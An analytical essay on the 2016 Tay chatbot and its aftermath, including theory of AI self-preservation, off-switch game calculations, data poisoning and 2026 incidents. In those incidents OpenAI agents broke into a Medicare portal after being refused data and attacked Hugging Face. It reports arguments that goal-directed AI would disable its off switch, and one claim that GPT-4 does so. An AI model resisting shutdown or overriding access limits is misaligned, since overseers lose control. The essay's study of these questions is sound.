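The underlying disagreement is about what designers may expect of users. Neff and Nagy read Lee's post as expressing a common view that people should use a technology properly and as its makers intended. On this view, abuse is an exception, and the abuser is mainly responsible for it. Sinders and Chiel thought abuse was so common on Twitter in 2016 that designers had to treat it as part of normal use. In their view, a bot that behaved well only if nobody provoked it was therefore defective from the start.

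How blame is divided also depends on the tweet. A user who dictated a sentence chose every word, while Microsoft supplied the audience and the command that made Tay repeat it. The user who asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist did nothing wrong, and if Tay's answer came from data Microsoft had collected before the launch, no user on 23 March was to blame for it.

### A study of 1,000 tweets

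Neff and Nagy also studied how ordinary Twitter users assigned blame. They searched for tweets with the hashtags #taytweets, #tayandyou and #tay from 23 March to 6 April 2016, a period that includes Tay's accidental return. They collected 1,000 of these tweets, each by a different user, that commented on Tay's actions and personality. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their individual notes to find blind spots in their interpretations.

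They found two broad themes. In the first, users saw Tay as a victim, describing the bot as naive and vulnerable, and as a reflection of the dark side of human behaviour. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, but if the village is Twitter, the child becomes a vulgar, racist troll. Another asked why Microsoft should apologise, since Tay "just held up a mirror". Some blamed millennials, the generation Tay was imitating.

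In the second theme, users saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the killer machines of the Terminator films and to Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel's comics. Some suspected that Microsoft was using the bot to learn about human weaknesses and manipulate people. One predicted that AI would follow human vulnerabilities until people "end up with AI Trump". Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, also appeared in the first theme, where users saw Tay as a mechanical reflection of American politics.

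Neff and Nagy argue that Tay's behaviour came from the combination of its design and its use, which they call "symbiotic agency". They were not satisfied with the view that people have all the power and technology is neutral until somebody corrupts it, or with the view that technology is out of control and people can do little about it. Microsoft meant Tay to be a toy for young people, but users had their own ideas of what a chatbot was for. Many took it for an objective picture of what people think, which Microsoft had not intended and a chatbot of that kind could not provide.

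They support their theory by noting that "functionally similar code" had behaved far better in China than in the United States. But the two bots may have differed in their code and filters as well as their users, which would weaken the comparison.

The study is more useful as a description of two attitudes than as a measure of public opinion. Neff and Nagy do not report how many of the 1,000 tweets belonged to each theme, and they print only five examples of each. One of the examples for Tay as a victim expresses little sympathy, calling the bot a success because it had become exactly like a millennial troll. They also do not say that they picked the tweets at random. Even a random sample of 1,000 would have covered less than 1% of the tweets about the incident, by Visibrain's count.

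The choice of tweets may also have shaped the result. Neff and Nagy looked for tweets about Tay's actions and personality, and found that people talked about Tay as if it could act and had a personality. A tweet that only criticized Microsoft's software testing might not have met their criteria, so the study cannot show how many users blamed the company. Neff and Nagy acknowledge that their method has limitations and say its purpose is to understand how people feel about their actions and justify them.

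### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Lee had apologised for not foreseeing the attack, but the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told TechRepublic that the outcome "was to be expected". *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) gives the most detailed argument for this view.

They write about "learning software", by which they mean any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays the same after release. If it goes wrong, somebody who understands the code can usually trace the error to its cause and correct it. Learning software keeps changing while people use it, often inside a neural network that even its developers find hard to interpret. The developers cannot be sure what it will do next and may not know how to correct it quickly.

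Microsoft's team might not have been able to predict these particular tweets, but it could have predicted that Tay would do something unexpected. Miller and colleagues conclude that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". In their view, learning software always has the sort of vulnerability Lee mentioned, so developers should plan for it before release. They judge the takedown "reactive, not proactive" and add that Microsoft may have been responding to the public outcry instead of the tweets themselves.

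The three had been giving similar warnings for years, so this is not merely hindsight. In 2008 they wrote that designers, buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys such software share the responsibility for avoiding harm. In 2011 they wrote that they would rather have artificial agents be "boringly predictable" than able to adapt as people do. But these warnings were very general, and although they would have given Microsoft reason to be careful, they would not have led it to look for a repeat command.

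A more serious problem is that Miller and colleagues assume Tay learned its offensive language from users. If users dictated most of the worst tweets through the repeat command, the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with those tweets. A repeat command is fixed code, so anyone who knew about it could have predicted its effects much more easily than the effects of learning. This would weaken Miller and colleagues' explanation of the failure but strengthen their charge against Microsoft. Sinders's and Quinn's criticisms hold either way.

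Miller and colleagues make four demands of people who develop learning software for the public:

1. They should control the environment in which the software first learns, for example by working with volunteers and regulating what the volunteers say to it.
2. Laws should protect the public, and something like a university's ethics board should review such software before its release.
3. Developers should be open about the software, especially about what they do not know about it.
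4. They should test and filter more, and wait longer before the public comes into contact with the software, than they would with ordinary programs.

The second demand follows from Microsoft's own description of Tay as a "social and cultural experiment". Universities normally need approval for experiments on people, and Miller and colleagues think an ethics board would probably have objected to Tay. They compare the case with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck. The Tesla's driver had chosen to try the system, but the truck driver had not. Similarly, people who wrote to Tay had at least decided to talk to a bot, whereas Quinn became a target because another user brought up the name.

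Some of their practical suggestions are less convincing. They write that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public, but they do not consider that it would have prevented Tay from replying instantly. They also recommend the approach of Candid, a social network whose software learned to judge users' posts and withheld the worst ones. Candid avoided Tay's problem because its software did not publish any text of its own, but Microsoft wanted a bot that could hold a conversation.

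### Nadella's explanations

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke about Tay at Build, the company's developer conference, on the morning of 30 March, only hours after the bot had accidentally come back online. According to Microsoft's transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), he told the audience that AI should augment people's abilities, earn their trust and bring out "the best of humanity, not the worst". He said Microsoft had quickly realised that Tay was "not up to this mark", and that the company was "back to the drawing board". He wanted to learn why XiaoIce and its Japanese counterpart, Rinna, worked differently.

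GamesBeat's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella dances around controversies, but doesn’t challenge any head on* noted that Nadella mentioned Tay only briefly and did not apologise again. He had a reason not to dwell on it, because in the same speech he presented bots as the new applications, and his colleagues announced tools for building them on Skype.

In an interview with Quartz that September, Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI has to be "resilient to attacks". He compared the problem to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a website with traffic until it stops working. He said AI must also withstand a "corpus attack", which pollutes the data so that the system learns the wrong thing. His description of this kind of attack, known as data poisoning, gives some support to the view that Tay learned from the trolls. But he was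 speaking about the defences that AI needs in general, and he did not say that polluted data had caused any particular tweet.

He also defended the launch, saying that Tay was a prototype and a research project, and that nobody had promised it would be perfect, as they might with a new version of Windows. He complained that the media no longer distinguished prototypes from released products, but accepted that this was bound to happen with a public test. Miller and colleagues argue instead that a company experimenting on the public needs to take more care than one releasing a finished product, because it knows less about what will happen.

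Tay led Nadella to ask what quality assurance means for such a system, and whether a company should launch it on public data at once or "launch in a different corpus first and watch". The second option resembles the controlled environment that Miller and colleagues later called for.

### Zo and its topic filters

Microsoft released Tay's English-language successor, Zo, in December 2016. Zo started on the messaging app Kik, where normally only the people in a chat see a bot's answers, and later became available on Facebook Messenger, GroupMe, Skype and Twitter. This more gradual launch fits Nadella's idea of watching a bot in one place before releasing it in another, although he did not mention Zo in the interview. People had also abused Tay on Kik, so launching Zo there did more to limit how many people would see an offensive reply than to prevent one.

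Zo had much wider topic filters than Tay. It refused to continue when a user mentioned the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether the remark was hostile, friendly or neutral, but would discuss Christianity. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin wrote in *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) that Zo was "politically correct to the worst possible extreme" and turned judgmental as soon as a user raised a forbidden subject.

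Her criticism shows the problem with such a filter, which reacts to the subject and ignores what the user says about it. If a Jewish teenager tells the bot that she has been practising a passage from the Torah for a ceremony, the filter treats her like somebody who wants to start an argument about Jews, while a Christian teenager who mentions his confirmation gets an ordinary conversation. Microsoft probably chose the subjects to avoid insults to religious and ethnic minorities, but the filter stopped members of those minorities from talking to the bot about their own lives.

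The filters also missed some offensive replies. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Qur'an violent in a conversation about healthcare. Checking Zo's replies for the word "Qur'an" would have caught this, so perhaps Zo had no such check at the time, or Microsoft added the word to the list only afterwards. The same month, Business Insider got Zo to describe a version of Windows as spyware, which embarrassed Microsoft but harmed no one else.

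Zo ran for more than two and a half years, far longer than Tay, without causing a scandal on the same scale. Microsoft withdrew it in stages during 2019, starting with Twitter, Skype and Kik in March and ending with GroupMe in September. The filters may have helped, but Zo also began in private chats and attracted less attention, and its developers knew what had happened to Tay. As with XiaoIce, there were too many differences to identify a single cause.

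### Which later changes came from Tay

Many writers credit Tay with later improvements in AI safety. The best evidence for a link comes from Microsoft's own executives. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella said the episode had "really influenced our design principles", as Shepherd reported in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He added that Microsoft had to be able to foresee such attacks and was working on how to test AI and keep it under control. He did not name a principle Microsoft had added or changed because of Tay. At Build, a week after Tay's launch, he had said the company's principles were already guiding its work on other products.

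Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar claim on the podcast Hard Fork in February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he said Microsoft had learned from Tay that "we need to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", not that it should never do such a thing again. Scott was speaking in the week that Microsoft presented a new chatbot for its search engine, Bing, so he had an interest in showing that the company had learned from Tay. He also joined Microsoft after the Tay episode, so his remark is better evidence of how the company's leaders later told the story than of what they decided in 2016.

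The link to Tay is less direct in *Responsible bots*, the ten guidelines for conversational bots that Microsoft published in November 2018. Among other things, Microsoft advised developers to make a bot respect cultural norms, guard against misuse, hand a conversation over to a person when the bot cannot handle it, and accept responsibility for how the bot operates. Lili Cheng, who announced the guidelines, had directed the Microsoft lab that developed Tay. Tay very likely played some part in the advice on misuse, but Microsoft was also selling tools for building bots and had reason to give its customers such advice even if Tay had never existed.

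Zo's filters are also very likely connected to Tay, even without a statement from Microsoft about why it chose the subjects to filter. They address a weakness that Tay had made obvious, and Zo came out only nine months after Tay.

Claims about Tay's effect on the whole industry have the least support. *Em 2016, a Microsoft lançou uma IA chamada Tay no Twitter* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, says that the episode permanently changed how companies develop conversational AI. It lists filters, training on selected data and red teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release. It also says that Tay sped up the writing of guidelines at large technology companies. The article cites no document or developer for these claims. It says that Microsoft switched Tay off for good after sixteen hours, although Tay returned on 30 March, and it advertises the magazine's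 own AI course.

Two of the practices on Exame's list, filters and selected data, predate Tay's failure, since Microsoft said it had used both for Tay. The episode may have persuaded companies to use them more thoroughly, but showing this would require a record from the time, such as an internal review of the incident or a test procedure that refers to it.

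## How Tay is used to argue that AI can be switched off

People who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous often say that its owners could always switch it off. Published versions of this argument rarely mention Tay, though it seems like an obvious example.

### Who cites Tay, and for what

The clearest use of Tay as a precedent for shutdown is in a footnote to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on what AI companies should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The footnote cites Tay and Galactica as evidence that shutting down a malfunctioning model is not uncommon. Galactica was a language model that Meta built for scientific text and withdrew after three days because it made things up.

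The paper warns in the same footnote that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before that had happened. The paper cites Tay as evidence that developers have switched off bad models, but it still urges companies to prepare for emergency shutdowns.

In the first week of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Futurism (2023) described Tay as one of the "archetypical examples of a company losing control of cutting-edge AI". Yet the same article credited Microsoft with getting rid of Tay swiftly. It complained that Bing was still online although it had listed ethnic slurs and threatened users, and suggested that a company less eager to enter the AI market would have withdrawn it. The two views of Tay are compatible, because Microsoft could still shut the bot down after losing control of what it said.

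Some commentators in March 2016 found Tay reassuring because it was incompetent, rather than because it could be switched off. Public Radio Tulsa titled its story *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), and the Daily Parker took comfort that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, was "still a long way off". That comfort disappears as AI improves, whereas the off-switch objection is supposed to apply to highly capable systems as well.

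Other writers draw lessons unrelated to switching AI off. That week the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, published an article by Matt Scherer about who should be legally responsible when a system learns bad behaviour from the public. If people had been citing Tay to support the off-switch objection, the institute would have had good reason to answer it. Ethics Unwrapped uses Tay to teach students about trust in AI, and the course provider SuperHi calls it a "classic example of unintended negative consequences". MITRE and the Institute for National Security Studies treat it as a case of data poisoning.

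Critics of the off-switch objection don't treat Tay as its standard example either. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), three years before Tay existed, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro reported that roboticists commonly told nervous onlookers "We can always unplug it!" The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up the claim that people can just "switch them off" in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, but he did not mention Tay, which was still recent news. He did not mention it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) either, where he called "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers.

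The objection that AI can be switched off is common and older than Tay, but Tay is a less standard example of it than some people claim. People may mention Tay more often in conversation or on social media, but nobody has counted.

### The argument in steps

Since hardly anyone has written the argument out, it has to be reconstructed. A fair version has four steps:

1. Tay behaved in ways that Microsoft had not intended.
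2. Microsoft stopped it within a day.
3. Later AI systems also run on machines that their owners control.
4. Their owners can therefore stop them too.

The Tay episode supports only the first two steps. The conclusion depends on the third, and on an unstated assumption that whoever controls the machine can stop the program. This was true of Tay. Once Microsoft's staff decided to stop the bot, they did not have to outwit it. If a later system could copy itself to other computers, or persuade the person in charge to leave it running, its owner might control the original machine and still fail to stop it.

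The argument therefore works only for systems that, like Tay, do nothing to prevent a shutdown. More examples of the same kind would not help much, because withdrawing even a thousand simple chatbots without difficulty would be strong evidence only about simple chatbots. The argument also shows only that owners could stop a system, not that they would notice the danger in time or be willing to act.

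### Why a planning system might resist

The main reply to the off-switch objection is that a system which plans towards a goal has a reason to keep running. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, argued this using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so letting somebody turn it off is one of the worst things it can do for its goal.

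Suppose the robot would win 1,000 games on average if it kept running, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owner will switch it off before the first one. Its expected total is 900 wins if it leaves the switch alone, and 995 if it disables the switch and misses five wins while doing so. Even without a fear of death, the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the wins a shutdown would prevent, is greater than the number of wins it would miss while disabling it.

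In 2013 Omohundro took the example further, arguing that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist to prevent further attempts, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complained that people still rejected the argument as "anthropomorphizing" or as true only of evolved creatures. In his view, it applies to almost any simple goal, with a few odd exceptions such as the goal of turning oneself off.

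The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the conditions more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that an agent has a reason to preserve itself if its final goal extends some way into the future and its continued existence makes success more likely, even if its designers gave its survival no value. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, he pointed out, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

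Bostrom also noted that, unlike a person, a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as another with the same goal continues. Such a program might let its owner switch off one machine without resisting. This would not support the off-switch objection, because another copy would still pursue the goal.

In Russell's version, a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch anything once it is off. In 2019 he added that people can no more "just switch off" a superintelligent machine than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". The rules of Go allow anyone to put stones there, but the opponent has looked further ahead. Russell concluded that switching the machine off "won't work". His argument establishes that the machine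 would have a reason to prevent the shutdown. The further conclusion that it would succeed requires the machine to be as far ahead of its owners as AlphaGo is of an ordinary player.

Headlines can also exaggerate how hard it would be to switch off AI. The International Business Times article *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reports Bostrom as saying that the first AI to surpass human capabilities will be impossible to switch off. In the talk it quotes, he says that switching off a system is "not necessarily so easy" if people have come to depend on it, and asks where the off switch to the internet is. He also asks why the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals never switched off humanity, though they had reasons to.

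None of these arguments applies to Tay. The methods Tay might have used (rules, retrieval and text generation) all select a reply to a message, without comparing a future in which the bot is running with one in which it is not. The claim that Tay did nothing more is an inference, but no evidence from the episode contradicts it.

Tay, like XiaoIce, may have favoured replies that kept people talking, but that is different from acting to make sure it could talk to them again later. Tay came back online on 30 March because Microsoft's staff had activated it by mistake, not because it had resisted being shut down.

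A shutdown tests the self-preservation argument only if the system has a goal that the shutdown would frustrate, information that the shutdown may be coming, and some action that could prevent it. Tay did not meet these conditions, so its shutdown is not evidence for or against Omohundro and Russell's argument. A reader's comment under *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes a more relevant experiment, which gives the language model GPT-4 a goal in a simple text world, puts a safety mechanism in its way, and checks whether it disables the mechanism. The commenter claims that GPT-4 does so fairly consistently, but gives no data.

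### The off-switch game

The arguments about chess and coffee robots assume that the machine is certain of its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what happens if it is not. Russell was one of the four researchers. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

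- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. A rational human who knows the true value allows the action in the first case and blocks it in the second.

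| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is harmful (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the human's decision removes the 20 percent risk of losing 20. Even if the robot is fairly confident the action is good, it does better by leaving the switch working.

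The result does not depend on these numbers. Let E stand for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting for a rational human is worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, so waiting is never worse. If the robot thinks that both good and harmful outcomes are possible, waiting is strictly better.

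Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. The argument works only if the robot treats that choice as evidence about U. If it thinks the off switch goes off at random, a shutdown contains no information and the robot gains nothing by allowing it.

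### When the result fails

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the chance of harm in the example is 1 percent instead of 20, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. If the robot is certain that the action is good, the two options are worth the same, and any chance that the human will block the action by mistake makes bypassing the human the better choice.

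The robot has to account for human mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. In the original example, waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third. For the robot that is 99 percent sure of itself, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, and it should wait only if the human errs less than about 2 percent of the time. A confident robot therefore needs a far more reliable supervisor than an uncertain one does to have a reason to leave the switch alone.

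Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But a robot could wrongly apply the same reasoning to a competent adult if it is too sure of its own judgement or underestimates the adult's.

They also derived a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

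Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is the rate at which this probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions follow the true value closely. The second term is large if the robot strongly favours one option and expects the human to overrule it often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the simple model of human error as unrealistic. It allows for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

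The robot in the basic game can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide what to do.

The human in the basic game also knows the value of the action. In reality, a robot may have seen something that its owner has not. If the robot expects the owner to block every unfamiliar proposal out of caution, then in the example waiting is worth 0, while acting is still worth 4. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers situations like this, where the players do not see everything.

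The game's most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human. Omohundro's chess robot has no such goal, so learning that its owner objects gives it no reason to stop. The game describes a way to design a machine that accepts being switched off, but it is not a prediction that people will build machines this way.

### The defenders' answers

People who still trust the off switch can point out that an AI with a reason to resist shutdown may not be able to. A program needs a computer, and a developer that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off access or power without the model's cooperation. *Deployment Corrections* lists several methods, including withdrawing the model from the market, disconnecting part of a data centre and destroying the model's data. Omohundro and Russell imagine a machine far more capable than its owners, and therefore able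 to resist. Their argument is weaker for a system that could not get round even simple controls.

But this defence covers only developers that keep control of their models, and *Deployment Corrections* notes that not all do. If a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the company can no longer switch off every copy. For models that stay on the owner's servers, the defence has to be checked again as their abilities grow, and Tay's shutdown is no substitute for that check.

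Defenders also deny that AI systems will have goals that oppose shutdown. Russell quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, as saying that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct "unless we build these emotions into them". He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories of AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replies that self-preservation will emerge as a subgoal of whatever objective the machine has, whether or not anyone builds in such an instinct. This answers LeCun only if the machine plans broadly enough to recognise shutdown as an obstacle to its objective.

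Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues against that condition. A chess program looks for good moves in a search space that its programmers have defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. It can consider moving a bishop, but it can't consider someone pulling out its plug, because that isn't a chess move. More computing power would only let it search the same space more deeply, so it would never start to defend itself against its owner.

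This is right about ordinary chess programs, and much the same could be said of Tay, which searched for replies. But Omohundro was describing a robot that chooses among actions in the world and can model their effects, including the effects of being turned off. The essay anticipates the question of what happens when the search space is wider. The two sides are partly talking about different machines. They still disagree about systems that can write and run programs, use other people's computers or send messages on their own. The actions such a system can consider may include keeping itself running.

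Even then, resistance is not inevitable. Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and in 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals was extremely hard. He did warn that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt by Nate Soares and others to adjust a robot's goal so that it would let people switch it off. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Omohundro and Russell think designers would have to take care to prevent resistance, while LeCun thinks it would occur only if designers built it in.

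In the off-switch game, designers can give a robot more reason to let its owner decide whether to switch it off by making it less certain of what the owner wants, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies chooses worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available to the robot. A company selling a capable assistant would therefore have a commercial reason to make it more confident, which would also weaken its reason not to disable the off switch.

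## What made this shutdown easy, compared with later cases

The arguments about chess and coffee robots concern machines that might resist being switched off. Tay did not resist, but Microsoft had other advantages too. Five conditions made the bot easy to stop:

1. The harm was public within hours.
2. Microsoft ran the only copy.
3. Nobody depended on Tay, and it earned nothing.
4. Microsoft wanted it stopped.
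5. Tay could only post text, and had neither the means nor the aim of continuing.

Later cases have lacked one or more of these conditions. Some still ended in a quick shutdown, so the conditions make a shutdown easier but are not all necessary.

### The harm was public within hours

Tay insulted people from a public account known to belong to Microsoft. The company hardly needed to monitor the bot, because users posted screenshots of its worst tweets all day.

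In June 2026, an AI agent broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and nobody noticed for weeks. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task on its own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running this one in an internal test and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke in after the portal refused it some of the data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

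| Date in eastern Australia | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) | 0 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security staff find the email |
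| 15 September | 88 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | 97 | The Australian public learns of the breach |

OpenAI found the incident only by reviewing its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company began looking for such behaviour after its agents attacked another organisation in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the breach.

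The government had also missed the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He was also angry that OpenAI took four weeks to report the incident after recording it. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

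The damage was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The test had presumably ended long before August, so there was no longer an agent to switch off. An off switch would have helped only if somebody had been watching the agent while it was running.

Tay tweeted under its own name, so Microsoft also knew the source of the harm. In a later case, the harm became public before its source was known. The model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not yet know this. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel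 some stolen passwords and keys that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

These cases cannot show how often such harm goes unnoticed, since an incident becomes known only once somebody has noticed it.

### One company ran the only copy

Microsoft controlled Tay's program and account, and nobody else had a copy. The same kind of control still works for shutting down much more capable systems.

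On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order concerning two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had to disable both models for all its customers. The order itself barred only foreign nationals from using the models, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, perhaps because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

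The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw an advanced model within hours if no one else has a copy, though it isn't evidence about a model that tries to prevent its withdrawal.

A developer gives up this control when it publishes a model's weights, because other people can then run their own copies. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, the developer can remove the files from its site and warn people not to use them, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines and may not know who has them.

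A published model is harder to withdraw than a bot that runs only on its maker's servers. The South Korean chatbot company Scatter Lab posted some of its AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2019 and left them there until January 2021. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator found 1,431 private messages in the material, with 22 people's first names and 34 locations. Scatter Lab could take the files down, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep the models and the messages.

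This limit matters more as downloadable models improve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source models, will soon be about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide. But if the prediction is right, some future model with these abilities will have no owner who can withdraw it.

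Published weights also help people defend themselves against an attack. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents with help from a Chinese model with public weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. No developer or government could have cut off Hugging Face's access to that model during the defence, the way Anthropic's customers were cut off in June.

Sometimes the company that wants to withdraw a system does not run it. In late 2026, Apple removed Talkie from its App Store after journalists reported that the app's chatbots had sent sexual messages to children. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users on its app and website, according to Cuthbertson's *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children*. Apple could stop people from getting the app through its store, but it did not control the website, and apps already installed normally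 keep working. Only the developer, the Chinese company MiniMax, could have stopped the chatbots from answering.

### Nobody depended on Tay, and it earned nothing

Tay was free, experimental and less than a day old. When Microsoft took it offline, no customer lost a service and no other product stopped working.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a similar failure in July 2025 but was in a very different commercial position. It answers users on X, as Twitter is now called. After an update, it praised Adolf Hitler and made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames, as reported in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The two episodes are strikingly alike until the shutdown:

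| | Tay, 2016 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start (Eastern time) | 23 March, 8:14 am: first tweet | 8 July, about 2 am: faulty update |
| End (Eastern time) | 24 March, 12:20 am: last tweet | 8 July, about 6:13 pm: xAI disables Grok on X |
| Length | 16 hours 6 minutes | About 16 hours 13 minutes |
| Company's apology | 25 March | Late on 11 July |
| Afterwards | Never returned, except by accident | Answering on X again within days |

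Tay's sixteen hours were its entire first day in public, whereas Grok's were the time that xAI says the update was active. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so Grok may have been offensive for less than sixteen hours.

xAI gave a much more detailed explanation than Microsoft had. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames old instructions that the update had added by mistake. Among other things, they told Grok to answer a post "just like a human, keep it engaging" and to match its tone. If a thread already contained extremist posts, Grok tended to continue in the same way. The explanation is less convincing for the Nazi references that, as Engadget reported, Grok sometimes made without any prompting.

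xAI also said that the fault lay outside the language model itself. It disabled Grok's replies on X but left every other service that used the model running. It then deleted the instructions, tested the bot on the threads that had caused the trouble, and let it answer on X again. So it is true that the product carried on, but xAI did first switch off the part that was causing offence.

xAI had a lot to lose from a longer shutdown of Grok. On 14 July, three days after its apology, it announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). This does not prove that xAI brought Grok back for the money. The company believed it had found a fixable fault, and Grok had worked on X before the update. Microsoft had no earlier version of Tay that had worked in public, because Tay failed on its first day.

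Users can also depend on a chatbot emotionally. In July 2026, China introduced strict rules for companion chatbots, and ByteDance and Alibaba disabled humanlike features in their apps to comply. Cuthbertson reports a broad backlash from users who had become deeply attached to their virtual characters.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Anthropic all withdrew something people were using because of government rules or orders. It is harder to say whether they would have withdrawn popular products on their own judgement, and Tay's shutdown does not help to answer that.

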